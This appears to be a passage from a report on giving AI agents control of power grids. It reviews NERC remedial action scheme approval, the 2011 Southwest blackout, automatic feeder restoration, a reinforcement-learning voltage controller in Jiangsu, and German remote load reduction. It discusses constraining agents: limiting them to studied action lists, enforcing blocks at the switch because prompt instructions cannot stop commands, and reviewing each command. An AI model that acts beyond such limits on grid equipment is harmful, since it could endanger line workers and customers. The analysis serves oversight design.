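Mekkanen (2021) wrote in *IEC 62351 Data and Communication Security*, a report for the University of Vaasa, that manufacturers had not yet widely adopted IEC 62351 because it was so recent. That explanation is only partly convincing, since IEC published the first parts of the series in 2007. Cost and the long life of substation equipment probably mattered too.

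Large manufacturers now offer many of the functions. Siemens' *SICAM / SIPROTEC System Hardening for Substation Automation and Protection* (2024) covers four parts of IEC 62351, central role management for field devices, and a way to block settings changes over IEC 61850. In Schneider Electric's *Configuring CAE cybersecurity*, only accounts with the SECADM or SECAUD role, both names from the standard, can open the tool that manages users and devices. GE's relays can take their user accounts from a central server.

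Buyers have also influenced relay security. *Protection and control devices* (2020), from the utility group Enel, made central authentication, digital certificates and security logging conditions for winning a contract to supply relays for the group's distribution substations. It also requires the maker of a relay's main processor to supply and support it for at least ten years. Relays often stay in service longer than that, so a substation can have a relay that checks tokens next to one that carries out any command the gateway sends. Before a company relies on roles to limit an agent, it has to find out which devices enforce those roles by going breaker by breaker and sending commands that the devices should refuse.

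## Remedial action schemes: how automatic tripping gets approved

Access rights determine which breakers a machine may operate, but opening a permitted breaker can still endanger the rest of the network. Grid companies already face this problem with remedial action schemes, which automatically trip lines, generators or customers' load. NERC's process for approving these schemes is the closest precedent for letting an AI agent act alone on the transmission grid.

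### A scheme that trips one generator

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the text of the standard PRC-012-2 with its supporting notes, describes a power station that supplies a load centre through two lines. Neither line can carry the station's full output alone. NERC gives no figures for this example. For illustration, the station here has three 300 MW generators, and each line is rated at 650 MW.

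1. All three generators run at full output, so each line carries 450 MW. The scheme arms itself, meaning that it gets ready to act, whenever the combined flow exceeds 650 MW. Below that level, one line could carry everything.
2. Lightning strikes one line, and its protection relays open the breakers at both ends. The whole 900 MW shifts to the other line, which is now 38% above its rating.
3. Relays report the open line to the scheme's controller, which sends a trip signal to one generator's breaker.
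4. The breaker opens about 0.15 seconds after the loss of the line. The remaining line carries 600 MW, and power stations elsewhere make up the missing 300 MW.

An overloaded line takes minutes to overheat, so an operator could often deal with a simple overload by hand. Schemes act within a fraction of a second mainly where a delay would let generators fall out of step with the rest of the grid. In both cases, engineers made every choice in this sequence in advance, including the trigger, the arming level and the generator to trip.

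### From filing to retirement

PRC-012-2 is fairly new. Earlier versions relied on regional review procedures that NERC had not submitted, so FERC (2020) recalls that it would neither approve those versions nor send them back. It approved the present one in FERC's *Order No. 837* (2017), and the standard took effect on 1 January 2021. It sets these deadlines:

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
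|---|---|---|
| File information on a new, functionally modified or retiring scheme | Owner | Before the change, with no minimum notice |
| Review the scheme and give written feedback | Reliability coordinator | Four full calendar months after receipt, or an agreed schedule |
| Resolve the problems found and obtain approval | Owner | Before the change, with no fixed period |
| Re-evaluate the scheme | Planning coordinator | At least every five full calendar years |
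| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate when expected | Owner | 120 full calendar days, or an agreed schedule |
| Submit a corrective action plan | Owner | Six full calendar months after notice or discovery of a deficiency |
| Carry out the plan | Owner | The plan's own timetable |
| Test how the scheme functions | Owner | At least every six full calendar years, or 12 for a limited-impact scheme |
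| Update the database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | At least every 12 full calendar months |

For schemes that already existed in 2021, Coyne gives 1 January 2026 as the deadline for the first re-evaluation and 1 January 2027 for the first functional test.

The owner's filing must include drawings, the conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes, the settings and logic that control it, and a summary of the studies behind it. The owner must also show that the scheme does not interfere with other schemes or protection systems. NERC gave the review to the reliability coordinator because it has the widest view of the network and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. The coordinator can ask others for help but makes the final decision.

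A scheme needs a new review if its owner changes the monitored conditions, the actions, the logic or the level of redundancy, or makes any hardware change beyond a like-for-like replacement. Correcting an error in the logic does not require a review, nor does changing a threshold if nothing else has to change. In NERC's example, an owner may lower an arming level from 500 to 450 MW without a review. But if a company later taps one of the station's two lines to supply new customers, the scheme has to monitor three line sections and its logic changes, so the owner must submit it for review again.

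Before retiring a scheme, an owner must also give the coordinator the planned date and the technical case for removal, because the grid must still meet its performance requirements for the events the scheme used to handle.

### The tests for failure and for inadvertent operation

The planning coordinator, which studies the network years ahead, must check that the scheme still works if one of its components fails when the scheme is needed. In the two-line example, if one relay's failure blocked the trip signal, the remaining line would stay at 900 MW. The owner can duplicate the relay, and can also arm two generators instead of one so that the flow falls to 600 MW even if one breaker sticks.

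The planning coordinator must also consider what happens if one faulty component makes the scheme operate when it should not. For example, a relay might wrongly report that a line is open, causing the scheme to trip a healthy generator. Even then, the grid must remain stable without cascading outages, equipment must stay within its ratings, and voltages must stay within limits during and after the disturbance.

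These tests can conflict. Arming two generators protects against a stuck breaker, but a false signal then removes 600 MW instead of 300 MW. Requiring two of three relays to agree reduces false trips but adds equipment that can fail. The planning coordinator repeats the analysis every five years because changes in load and network layout may make a once harmless false trip harmful.

Limited-impact schemes are exempt from both tests. The reliability coordinator may give a scheme this status only if neither a false operation nor a failure to operate could cause or contribute to cascading, instability or uncontrolled separation of the bulk electric system. The planning coordinator must check every five years whether the scheme still qualifies.

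In functional testing, the owner tests the physical scheme using the settings in service. The owner feeds in known conditions and checks that the controller processes them and sends the right commands in time. The scheme may be tested in segments, and when it operates correctly in a real event, that counts as a test of the segments that operated.

### Two unstudied schemes in the 2011 blackout

On 8 September 2011, a 500 kV line in Arizona tripped, and within 11 minutes about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California had lost power. The same line had tripped two months earlier without serious consequences. FERC and NERC (2012) mainly blamed poor planning and operators' poor view of neighbouring networks, but two automatic schemes made the outage much larger.

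One of them, the S Line scheme, was meant to protect a transformer at El Centro, in California's Imperial Valley, from overload. It monitored the flow on a 230 kV line and, when the flow reached a set level, tripped generation and then the line. That afternoon it tripped more than 400 MW of generation while the transformer was at 38% of its normal rating, although the transformer's own protection would not have acted until 178%. The scheme operated as designed, but the local utility had never coordinated its settings with that protection. The utility had since installed another transformer, so the scheme may no longer have been necessary.

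San Diego had been relying on the tripped generation, so it drew more power from the north, over lines that ran past the San Onofre nuclear plant. Another scheme at the plant cut all five lines when their combined flow stayed too high. This separated San Diego from the north. Both nuclear units tripped, and the city and much of Baja California lost power.

The owner of the San Onofre scheme had classed it as a "Safety Net" and believed that it did not have to study the effects. In FERC and NERC's simulations, if the S Line scheme had tripped only the line and not the generation, the San Onofre scheme would not have operated and only the Imperial Valley utility's customers would have lost power. San Diego would also have kept its supply if the San Onofre scheme had not operated.

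FERC and NERC also simulated a false operation of the San Onofre scheme on a normal day. Voltage was likely to collapse whenever San Diego's load exceeded 3,500 MW, which it had done for 851 hours in 2010, about 10% of the year. A false signal in any of those hours could have blacked out the area. FERC and NERC recommended that the companies promptly study the scheme and consider switching it off until the study was complete.

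PRC-012-2 addresses most of this. Its five-year evaluation covers interactions with other schemes, and the standard includes the false-operation test that the San Onofre scheme failed in simulation. But one weakness remains: if the western region had reviewed an older scheme and classed it as local, NERC accepts it as limited-impact from the start. The region had classed the S Line scheme as local. A planning coordinator would have to notice at the next evaluation that such a scheme can contribute to a cascade, and it can do so only if it also models the neighbouring utility's schemes.

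### RAND's simulations of many AI operators

The 2011 schemes had fixed settings that engineers could have studied together. AI agents might interact in less predictable ways. RAND, a US research organisation, explored this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), which adapts an existing game-theory model. Some players in the model run power stations and choose how much to generate, while others buy power for customers and choose how much load to serve. Each player earns its own payoff, but all incur a penalty when generation and consumption do not match.

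In every round, some players randomly lose communications. One randomly chosen player can then change its output or load if it is still connected. It chooses action *a* with probability exp(*T*·*u*(*a*)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available actions, where *u*(*a*) is the payoff. A higher *T* makes the best action more likely, but the player can still, on rare occasions, choose a poor one.

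The researchers gave the AI-enabled players one advantage at a time: more frequent turns, fewer lost connections, a stronger tendency to pick the best action, or a wider choice of actions. In the last case, players without AI could make only small changes from their current position, while those with AI could make any change. They tested one, three, six, 10 or 12 AI-enabled players of each kind, as well as cases with AI on one side only. They ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 rounds each time.

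Problems arose only when players had the wider choice. With few AI-enabled players, the system's overall score settled at around −15,000, near its best value of zero. As their number grew, more runs fell towards a poor state with a score of about −4.5 million. When one player made a large mistake, the next player often couldn't correct it. Limiting everyone to small changes made the runs stable, but at a score of around −970,000, far worse than the best results.

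In this model, the harm comes from large moves that others cannot offset, whoever makes them. The baseline runs, in which nobody had AI and everyone could make large changes, usually ended in the same poor state if they left the best one, so the results don't show that AI itself destabilises grids. RAND's plain-language article describes the work as simulations of "a working power grid" and reports that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but the model has no power lines that can overload or fail, and its players don't interpret anything. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and their working paper has not had formal peer review. The paper is weak evidence about real grids, but it gives a reason to study how several agents behave together before approving them one by one.

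### Which requirements carry over to an AI agent

NERC's glossary defines a remedial action scheme as a scheme that detects predetermined conditions and automatically takes corrective action. An agent that judges for itself when to act fits this definition poorly, so its owner could argue that the PRC-012 standard does not apply. The agent would not be excluded for running on ordinary software, because NERC lists personal computers among the platforms that owners have used successfully. A company can use the standard as a checklist whether or not it legally applies to the agent.

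Much of the approval process for remedial action schemes can easily be applied to AI agents. An outside reviewer can examine an agent before it enters service, and the owner can file a list of the equipment it may operate and the most load or generation it may trip. The control room can display whether the agent is in service, as NERC recommends for schemes. Re-evaluation makes as much sense for agents as for schemes, because a network change can make a previously safe command dangerous.

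The requirement to review each operation also suits AI agents, but the 120-day deadline is too long for them. A remedial action scheme may operate once in several years, so 120 days is reasonable. An agent that sends one command a day would have sent 120 more before the owner had to finish analysing the first. The owner must also check whether the response matched the design, which is hard if nobody specified how the agent should respond.

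The filing causes the most difficulty. An owner can write down that a conventional scheme trips one generator when a line opens and the flow exceeds 650 MW. A learned model's triggers are spread across its weights, and a language model's also depend on its instructions and the rest of its input. The owner can submit all of this, but the reviewer cannot tell from it what the agent will do.

Functional tests have the same weakness. If a relay-based scheme responds correctly to a simulated line loss, engineers can reasonably expect the same response next time. A language model may respond differently to the same input, and a small change in the input can change its decision even when the owner has turned off random sampling. An opinion piece in RTO Insider warns of "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism". Repeated tests can estimate how often an agent errs in the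 tested situations, but those situations are unlikely to include a rare combination of outages.

NERC's false-operation test assumes that a component has malfunctioned, but an AI agent can choose the wrong action when every component is working. A company should therefore test the effect of every command the agent can send, at the worst moment it could send it. Redundancy also helps less with agents, because two copies of one model will probably misread the same situation, whereas two relays rarely fail in the same way at the same time. Agreement between the copies is therefore weak evidence that a command is correct.

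Under PRC-012, each new model version would need a new review, which can take four months. Even a version released to fix a known error would need one, because it changes the logic far beyond that fix. An owner whose supplier releases a version every three months would have to skip some versions or keep the agent out of service.

NERC requires a study before an owner retires a scheme, because the grid may depend on it. A company may have to withdraw an agent's access within seconds, with no time for a study, so it should show before granting access that the grid meets its requirements without the agent.

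### Whether a list of studied actions closes the gap

An agent that can set 10 breakers to any position can produce 1,024 combinations, and engineers would have to study each one under many load conditions. If the agent can only choose from 12 listed actions, one at a time, engineers have 12 cases to study per load condition. Allowing any two actions together adds 66 pairs. With a short enough list, the false-operation test becomes practical again, and the company does not need to understand the agent's reasoning to know the worst that a single command can do.

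The list must also state the conditions under which each action is allowed. The grid could survive the opening of the five lines at San Onofre when San Diego's load was low, but a collapse was likely when the load was above 3,500 MW. The gate has to check those conditions and enforce a pause between actions so that the agent cannot combine actions that engineers studied separately. Where several companies use agents, someone also has to study their lists together to avoid repeating the 2011 problem.

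Even with a good list, the agent may choose badly or fail to act when needed. Restricting it to a list also loses some of the benefit of using AI, since the best response to an unusual event may not be on the list. If engineers also specify exactly when to take each action, the AI adds nothing, because a conventional scheme can do the same job.

The agent is most useful where several actions are safe but some are cheaper or more convenient. In the two-line example, tripping any of the three generators brings the flow down to 600 MW, so an agent could choose in advance which one to trip, based on fuel costs and maintenance. A fixed scheme would still control when to trip it, and would trip a default generator if the agent had made no choice.

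## Automatic switching and learned voltage control in service

Remedial action schemes, which protect the transmission grid, may go years without operating. Automatic switching is much more frequent on distribution feeders, the medium-voltage lines that supply neighbourhoods. When a fault cuts off a feeder, fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software at many utilities finds the damaged section, disconnects it and supplies the remaining customers from a neighbouring feeder, often without waiting for an operator's approval. Most FLISR programs follow fixed rules, but they have the same write access that an AI agent would need to move load between feeders.

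Controllers that learn their behaviour from data have a much more limited record. The best documented is Grid Mind, a voltage controller. A research institute of State Grid, China's largest grid company, developed it and tried it out in Jiangsu province from 2019.

### How a feeder restores itself

Suppose Feeder A and Feeder B start at different substations and meet at a tie switch, which is normally open. Two more switches, S1 and S2, divide Feeder A into three sections. Each section has 500 customers, who together draw 2 MW. Feeder B carries 5 MW and is rated at 8 MW. A tree falls on the middle section of Feeder A.

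1. The breaker at the substation trips, recloses in case the fault has cleared, and trips again. All 1,500 customers lose power.
2. The sensors at the breaker and at S1 have registered the fault current, but the sensor at S2 has not. The fault must therefore be between S1 and S2.
3. The program opens S1 and S2.
4. It closes the breaker, which restores the first section.
5. It compares Feeder B's 3 MW of spare capacity with the 2 MW that the last section drew before the fault, and closes the tie switch.

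The 500 customers in the middle stay without power until a crew removes the tree. If Feeder B had been carrying 7 MW, the program would have left the tie open, and the last section would also have had to wait.

Pepco Holdings, a utility group in and around Washington, D.C., runs its program on computers in the substations, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014). The program checks capacity using loads from before the fault, because a section without power draws nothing. The whole sequence generally takes less than a minute.

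### What the US evaluation measured

Between April 2013 and March 2014, FLISR systems at five US utilities operated 266 times. The Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the equipment, compared the actual outages with estimates of what would have happened without it. The totals below add up its figures for the two operating modes.

| Mode | Customers interrupted: estimate without FLISR | Actual | Reduction | Customer minutes: estimate without FLISR | Actual | Reduction |
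|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator confirms | 230,388 | 148,917 | 35% | 15.0 million | 7.9 million | 47% |
| Fully automatic | 231,799 | 104,781 | 55% | 20.7 million | 9.8 million | 53% |
| Total | 462,187 | 253,698 | 45% | 35.8 million | 17.7 million | 51% |

The department's summary gives larger savings of 270,000 customers and 38 million minutes, but its tables give about 208,000 customers and 18 million minutes. The 38 million is also more than the tables' estimate of what all the outages would have totaled without FLISR. The percentages are safer to use because they agree with the tables.

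Compared with operator confirmation, automatic mode greatly reduces the reported number of customers interrupted but only slightly reduces the customer minutes of interruption. This is largely because the industry counts an interruption only if it lasts five minutes or more, and an operator's confirmation can take that long. In the two-feeder example, suppose the repair takes two hours. If the program restores the outer sections within a minute, the utility reports 500 customers interrupted and 60,000 customer minutes. If an operator takes six minutes to confirm, it reports 1,500 customers and 66,000 customer minutes. Removing the operator shortens the outage by a few minutes for most customers.

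The comparison is also partly between companies, since CenterPoint Energy in Houston required confirmation throughout while most of the others let the equipment operate automatically. Several utilities had installed it on their worst feeders first, so the savings may be smaller elsewhere. The most serious gap for a decision on write access is that the results include no count of wrong operations, such as a switch closing onto a fault or a transfer overloading the neighbouring feeder.

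Later figures add little independent evidence. A 2019 presentation from the CIGRE US National Committee, part of an international association of grid engineers, credits FLISR with cutting customer outage minutes by 43% in Chattanooga and 85% in Naperville, Illinois. The Naperville figure matches the fall in the average customer's yearly outage time from 120 minutes in 1992 to 18 in 2010, but many other improvements could have contributed over those 18 years. The presentation's third example, a survey of five utilities, is the Department of Energy's evaluation.

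China Southern Power Grid tested a 110 kV restoration system in Shenzhen that it describes as AI-driven. China Daily (2025) reports that the system restored power in 17 seconds, 95% faster than manual operation, which implies that manual restoration takes nearly six minutes. Both reported figures come from the utility and concern one simulated fault. The article does not explain what the AI does that fixed rules could not.

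### From operator confirmation to automatic mode

NSTAR, a utility in Massachusetts, moved to automatic switching in stages. At first, operators worked out each switching sequence themselves. Next, a computer simulation determined the sequence, but an operator had to approve it before any switch moved. Finally, the program executed the sequence without an operator. NSTAR tested all 166 of its restoration loops (groups of linked feeders) in the approval stage and moved them to automatic operation in 2013.

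The U.S. Department of Energy does not say how many correct proposals NSTAR required from a loop before the change. That number matters because a feeder with two faults a year produces very little evidence in a trial of a few months. CenterPoint was more cautious and wanted more experience with its field devices and control software. It planned to test full automation on a few substations and feeders before extending it.

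Simulation can supply some of the missing cases. Georgia Power built a simulator, independent of both its control system and the FLISR software, that imitated messages from field devices. The utility used it to test scenarios and train operators without field trials. Its parent, Southern Company, found that the suppliers' two or three standard feeder templates did not fit its network, and ended up with 20. A program that has worked well on one feeder layout may therefore need a separate trial on another.

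Much of the trouble during these projects arose outside the switching logic. NSTAR found that its radio network did not reach some of the new switches, and batteries in field equipment often failed. The devices also needed more frequent software updates than traditional equipment, and each update required further tests. An advisory trial can miss such faults if the program only displays its proposals and operators carry them out by other means.

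### Disabling the scheme while crews work

A restoration program is dangerous to line workers because its purpose is to re-energise dead lines. Suppose a crew is repairing the last section of Feeder A, with S2 and the tie switch open. If the program treats the section as an ordinary outage, it may close the tie switch while the crew is touching the line.

When a crew works on a de-energised line, US workplace safety rules require the employer to tag any automatic or remote-controlled switch that could re-energise the line, at the point from which the switch is controlled, and to disable its automatic or remote control. In practice, the control room takes the affected feeders out of automatic mode, in addition to the usual tags, locks and earthing.

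When crews work on a live line, the utility applies a hot-line tag to the nearest upstream recloser, a pole-mounted breaker that normally recloses by itself after a fault. The tag blocks reclosing and remote close commands, and on many models it also makes the device trip faster. If a worker causes a fault, the recloser cuts power to the line and keeps it off. The tag also has to stop the restoration program from responding to the trip by supplying the same line from the other end.

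Taking one program out of automatic mode does not stop close commands that arrive by another route, and neither does a tag in the control room, so a block at the switch is more dependable. An AI agent would also need to be blocked at the switch, because an instruction in its prompt not to touch the feeder does not prevent it from sending the command. After the work, someone has to check that every switch is back in its normal position before returning the feeder to automatic mode. Otherwise, the program may start from a network layout that no longer exists.

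### Grid Mind and the Jiangsu prototype

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually learns to choose actions with higher rewards. GEIRI North America, State Grid's research institute in California, applied this to voltage control. Operators keep the voltage at each substation within a band, mainly by changing the voltage set points of generators and switching capacitors and reactors.

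The institute first trained an agent on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test network. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reported promising results in tens of thousands of scenarios. The large number of scenarios made the task look harder than it was. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) re-examined the experiment and found that the agent had learned two sets of set points that worked for every scenario. It could have chosen from 3,125 sets, since each of the five generators had five permitted values. Even with every load at 120% of its nominal value, voltages never fell too low, so the agent only had to correct high voltages.

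*Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), presented at FERC that June, described the project as "autonomous grid dispatch and control". In November, the institute installed a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe the prototype in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*. It covered the network at 220 kV and above around the city of Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants. Every five minutes, it took a snapshot of the network from the energy management system and calculated a voltage set point for each plant. Its task was to keep voltages between 97% and 107% of nominal and lines within their ratings, while cutting transmission losses by at least 0.5%.

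From 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020, the researchers collected 7,249 snapshots, covering about 60% of the five-minute intervals in that period. The agent found valid settings for 99.41% of them and reduced losses by 3.6% on average. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was out of range. The agent's settings fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five.

The researchers describe these studies as numerical simulations. They calculated the effect of each setting with the control centre's power-flow program, which predicts voltages and flows, and do not report sending any set points to a power plant. The results therefore do not show that the agent controlled the grid in Jiangsu. The paper also mentions a closed-loop pilot, then under way, in which an agent's commands would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. That would be write access, but it is unclear whether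 the pilot was completed or how it performed.

The test was also weaker than 99.41% implies. The researchers duplicated the snapshots, shuffled them and set aside 20% for testing. If they split the data after duplicating it, as their description suggests, most of the test snapshots were also in the training set. Even without duplicates, shuffling would have put nearly identical snapshots in both sets, because two snapshots taken five minutes apart usually differ very little.

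A second study from the institute casts doubt on how much the learning contributed. *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained agents with a program that chose set points at random, using 10,433 Jiangsu snapshots from January to March 2020. Both the agents and the program had to bring every voltage and line flow within limits in the simulator.

| Method | Unsolved test cases, out of 1,000 | Average attempts per solved case |
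|---|---|---|
| Random set points, up to 1,000 attempts | 13 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with some randomness | 16 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, always its preferred action | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation of successful random attempts | 21 | 1 |

Choosing set points at random solved the most cases. A company could test random set points on a network model before sending any to real generators, and a dozen power-flow calculations fit easily into five minutes. The trained agents' advantage was therefore speed, which matters little in a five-minute cycle. The comparison also supports checking an agent's proposals on a network model before release, because the company can then try again if a proposal fails, without the failed one reaching the grid.

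### Deployments reported since then

Chinese companies have announced many uses of AI on their grids since 2020, but few involve a learned controller with write access. In Zhejiang province, Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained agents to adjust line flows in planning studies, so the results went to engineers rather than equipment. The closest of these uses to operational control is in Nantong, a city in Jiangsu, but Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid applies AI in adjusting low-voltage circuit load in Nantong City* (2024) relays a company announcement and is not independent evidence. China Southern Power Grid's newest agent drafts a distribution network plan in 10 minutes, according to Shein's *China Southern Power Grid unveils AI to plan grids in 10 minutes* (2026).

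Researchers at China Southern Power Grid describe its AI more cautiously than the company's publicity does. In *Review and Prospect of Advanced Control Technologies for Digital Power Grid*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that reinforcement learning lacks built-in physical constraints and may choose actions that exceed equipment limits. They add that computing power, communications and algorithm reliability still limit large-scale use of real-time decision systems. The company has an interest in promoting its AI, which makes this assessment from its own research institute somewhat more credible.

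*RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests that researchers designed with the grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz, found that existing reinforcement-learning methods struggle with the hard physical limits of real grids. The US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects on 22 July 2026, several of them on grid operations. One, led by Siemens Energy with the municipal utility in Orlando, will rank switching options that relieve congestion. The trade magazine POWER reports that operators will review every recommendation before acting, and that nearly all the awards are for first-phase studies. GridMind, a separate system at Argonne National Laboratory built on language models, also only advises operators.

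Some developers have moved beyond simulation but have not yet used a live grid. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes laboratory tests of a voltage controller connected to real hardware. The researchers delayed messages and slowed the data links to see whether the controller still performed well, because ordinary simulations often leave out such problems.

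### What made the access acceptable

FLISR and the Jiangsu prototype have several features in common, yet only FLISR has a published record of acting alone.

| Feature | FLISR in automatic mode | Jiangsu voltage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible commands | Open or close a few named switches | Set the voltage at five power plants |
| How to undo a command | Return the switches to their normal positions | Restore the previous set point |
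| If the software stops | Dispatchers restore customers by hand | Generators hold their last set point |
| Trial before automatic use | Operators approved each sequence (NSTAR) | Simulation on snapshots from the control centre |
| Published record of commands | 266 operations, some with operator approval | None |

FLISR probably benefited most from having few commands, because engineers can study every useful arrangement of a handful of switches. The voltage agent could set each plant anywhere from 90% to 110% of nominal voltage. That was wider than the 97% to 107% it was supposed to maintain, so the command limits alone did not rule out a harmful setting. A company that gave such an agent write access could narrow the range and limit how far a set point may move in one step.

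Whether a command's effects can be undone depends on what happens before someone reverses it. If a transfer slightly overloads a feeder, the utility can undo it within minutes. A wrong voltage set point is also usually easy to correct, unless the voltage has already caused generators or customers' equipment to disconnect. Reversing a command cannot undo an injury to a line worker, so crew protection has to work independently of the restoration program.

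Both systems also have a simple fallback. If FLISR does nothing, customers wait for a dispatcher as they did before the utility installed it. If a voltage agent stops, the generators' own regulators keep holding the last set point while operators take over. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists the ability to take manual control among the conditions for operators to accept a new tool. The fallback weakens if the utility reduces its staff because the automation works well, or if operators lose practice.

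### Rare emergencies

Good results in routine operation are weak evidence of how a system will perform in rare emergencies. The Department of Energy's evaluation does not establish that all 266 FLISR operations were harmless. Even if they were, the true rate of harm could be as high as about one operation in 90, at 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to similar faults. Trees and failed equipment caused 43% of the outages, and a major storm can damage several feeders at once, including those with the spare capacity.

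The U.S. Department of Energy's *Smart Grid Investments Improve Grid Reliability, Resilience, and Storm Response* (2014) found that automated switching at three projects sped up restoration after storms and saved crews some trips. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, expects automated restoration to help in storms from minor to major. But the storm may also knock out the communications the program needs. The capacity check can also be wrong after a long outage, when heaters or air conditioners all start together and a section draws far more power than before the fault.

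The Jiangsu data cover a few winter months. Each snapshot describes a grid in a steady state, so the tests could not show how an agent would behave while voltages were collapsing or generators were falling out of step. The 2011 blackout in San Diego took 11 minutes from the first line trip, which would have given an agent on a five-minute cycle two or three snapshots. More steady-state data would not solve this problem. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that grid data come mostly from normal operation, that realistic data on adverse conditions are scarce, and that most AI methods proposed for power systems have never been deployed.

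A company can reduce the risk by having the automation stop in conditions the company has not tested, such as several simultaneous faults or missing measurements. Zhou and colleagues found a clear boundary between snapshots that set-point changes could correct and those they could not, so software may be able to identify some uncorrectable cases in advance and alert an operator. However, they drew that boundary from a single winter's data, so it could misclassify a summer emergency.

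## Remote reduction of customer load in Germany and Phoenix

Restoration programs and voltage controllers act on equipment that the grid company or a power station owns. A grid company can also relieve an overloaded line by making customers use less electricity, but this requires some control over the customers' equipment. German law gives grid companies this control over most new car chargers and heat pumps. In Phoenix, Arizona, a group of companies tried a voluntary version in 2025, in which a computing cluster reduced its consumption when demand on the grid was high.

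### What German law allows

Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act lets the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal energy regulator, set national rules for controlling customers' devices in return for lower network charges. It set them in *Beschluss BK6-22-300* (2023). Germany was planning for 500,000 new heat pumps a year and 15 million electric cars by 2030, and the regulator feared that grid companies would refuse to connect new devices for lack of capacity. Since 1 January 2024, grid companies may no longer refuse or delay a connection for that reason. In exchange, they can temporarily reduce the power the devices draw.

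The detailed rules are in an annex, *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen und steuerbaren Netzanschlüssen* (2023). They cover private car chargers, heat pumps with their backup heaters, air conditioning, and batteries while they charge. To be covered, a device must have a capacity above 4.2 kW, be connected at low voltage and have started operating after 2023. The rules exempt the emergency services' chargers, as well as heat pumps and cooling systems that serve an industrial process rather than living or office space. Older devices that already had a control agreement join the scheme by 2029. Other older devices join only if their owners opt in.

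Before reducing load, the grid company must show that excessive current or a voltage problem endangers its network. It must base this on a state estimate, which is a calculation of the network's loading from up-to-date measurements. The regulator presumes that the estimate is good enough if 15% of the connections in the area send readings every minute, or 7% if the company also measures the lines leaving the transformer. The reduction must be suitable and objectively necessary. Once the estimate shows a problem, the company must act, normally within five minutes, and treat all participating devices in the area alike.

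The customer always keeps a minimum:

| Case | Minimum power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One device under direct control | 4.2 kW | An 11 kW charger falls to 4.2 kW |
| Heat pump or air conditioning above 11 kW, under direct control | 40% of its capacity | A 20 kW heat pump falls to 8 kW |
| Several devices behind a home energy manager, none of them a large heat pump or air conditioner | 4.2 kW for the first, plus a reduced share for each of the others | Three devices share 4.2 + 2 × 0.75 × 4.2 = 10.5 kW |

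A home energy manager is a small controller that divides the permitted total among the household's devices. According to VDE FNN, a German forum for grid technology, it can add power from the customer's own solar panels to that total, whereas this power is not counted under direct control. Neither method affects lighting, cooking and other ordinary consumption. A device can still fall below the minimum if it cannot reach the ordered value, because it must then drop to the next lower value it can manage. For a device that can only be on or off, that may be zero.

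Companies that do not yet have enough measurements may use preventive control, which relies on planning data instead of a state estimate. They may use it for at most two hours a day and 24 months in any one area, and the option ends on 31 December 2028. The customer keeps the same minimum power supply.

For each reduction, the company must record the state estimate behind it, the devices affected, the size of the cut and its duration. It must keep these records for two years in a form that an outside expert can follow. Someone investigating an AI agent's commands would need records much more like these than the login records that NERC's CIP-007 requires. By the 15th of each month, the company also publishes the previous month's reductions by postcode. If it expects to intervene in the same area again, it must look for a remedy at once and include the area in its plans for expanding the network,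 so it cannot permanently substitute remote control for a larger cable.

Customers choose between two discounts, which the Bundesnetzagentur (2023) set at €110 to €190 a year or 60% off the network charge per kilowatt-hour. The first stays the same however often the grid company intervenes, and covers 50% to 95% of the network charges for a typical electric car. Customers who take it can add a network charge that varies by time of day. They must also indemnify the grid company against claims for damage from a reduction that followed the rules, except for injury caused by negligence and other damage caused by gross negligence.

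These rules do not require a person to decide on each reduction. Leaving aside any duties under EU AI law, a grid company could let an AI agent choose when to act, provided a state estimate supports each decision.

### From the grid company to the car charger

*Zuverlässigkeitsanalyse der Prozesskette für eine netzorientierte Steuerung nach §14a EnWG* (Weitzel, Echternacht and colleagues, 2026) describes the path a command takes at Schleswig-Holstein Netz, a grid company in northern Germany.

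1. A cloud-based program combines readings from smart meters and local substations into a state estimate and selects the devices to reduce.
2. A second program checks whether the selection is plausible and releases the commands.
3. The commands go to the platform of an "active external market participant", a role that allows a company to control devices through smart meters.
4. The systems of the gateway administrator, who manages the customers' smart-meter gateways, and of the control-box administrator open the way to the customer's building. The connection uses the mobile network or the power line itself.
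5. The gateway passes the command to a control box, which limits the device directly or sends a total to the home energy manager.

The grid company controls only the first part of this path. The metering company owns the gateway, the customer owns the charger, and the grid company cannot directly influence the gateway administrator's systems.

Technical guidelines from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security govern authentication. The gateway and the market participant identify themselves to each other with certificates from a national certificate system, as do the gateway and its administrator, the only party that may configure it. Because the gateway does not accept connections from outside, the administrator sends it a signed wake-up message, and the gateway checks the signature before opening a connection itself. On the customer's side, the gateway and the control box authenticate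 each other over a separate encrypted link.

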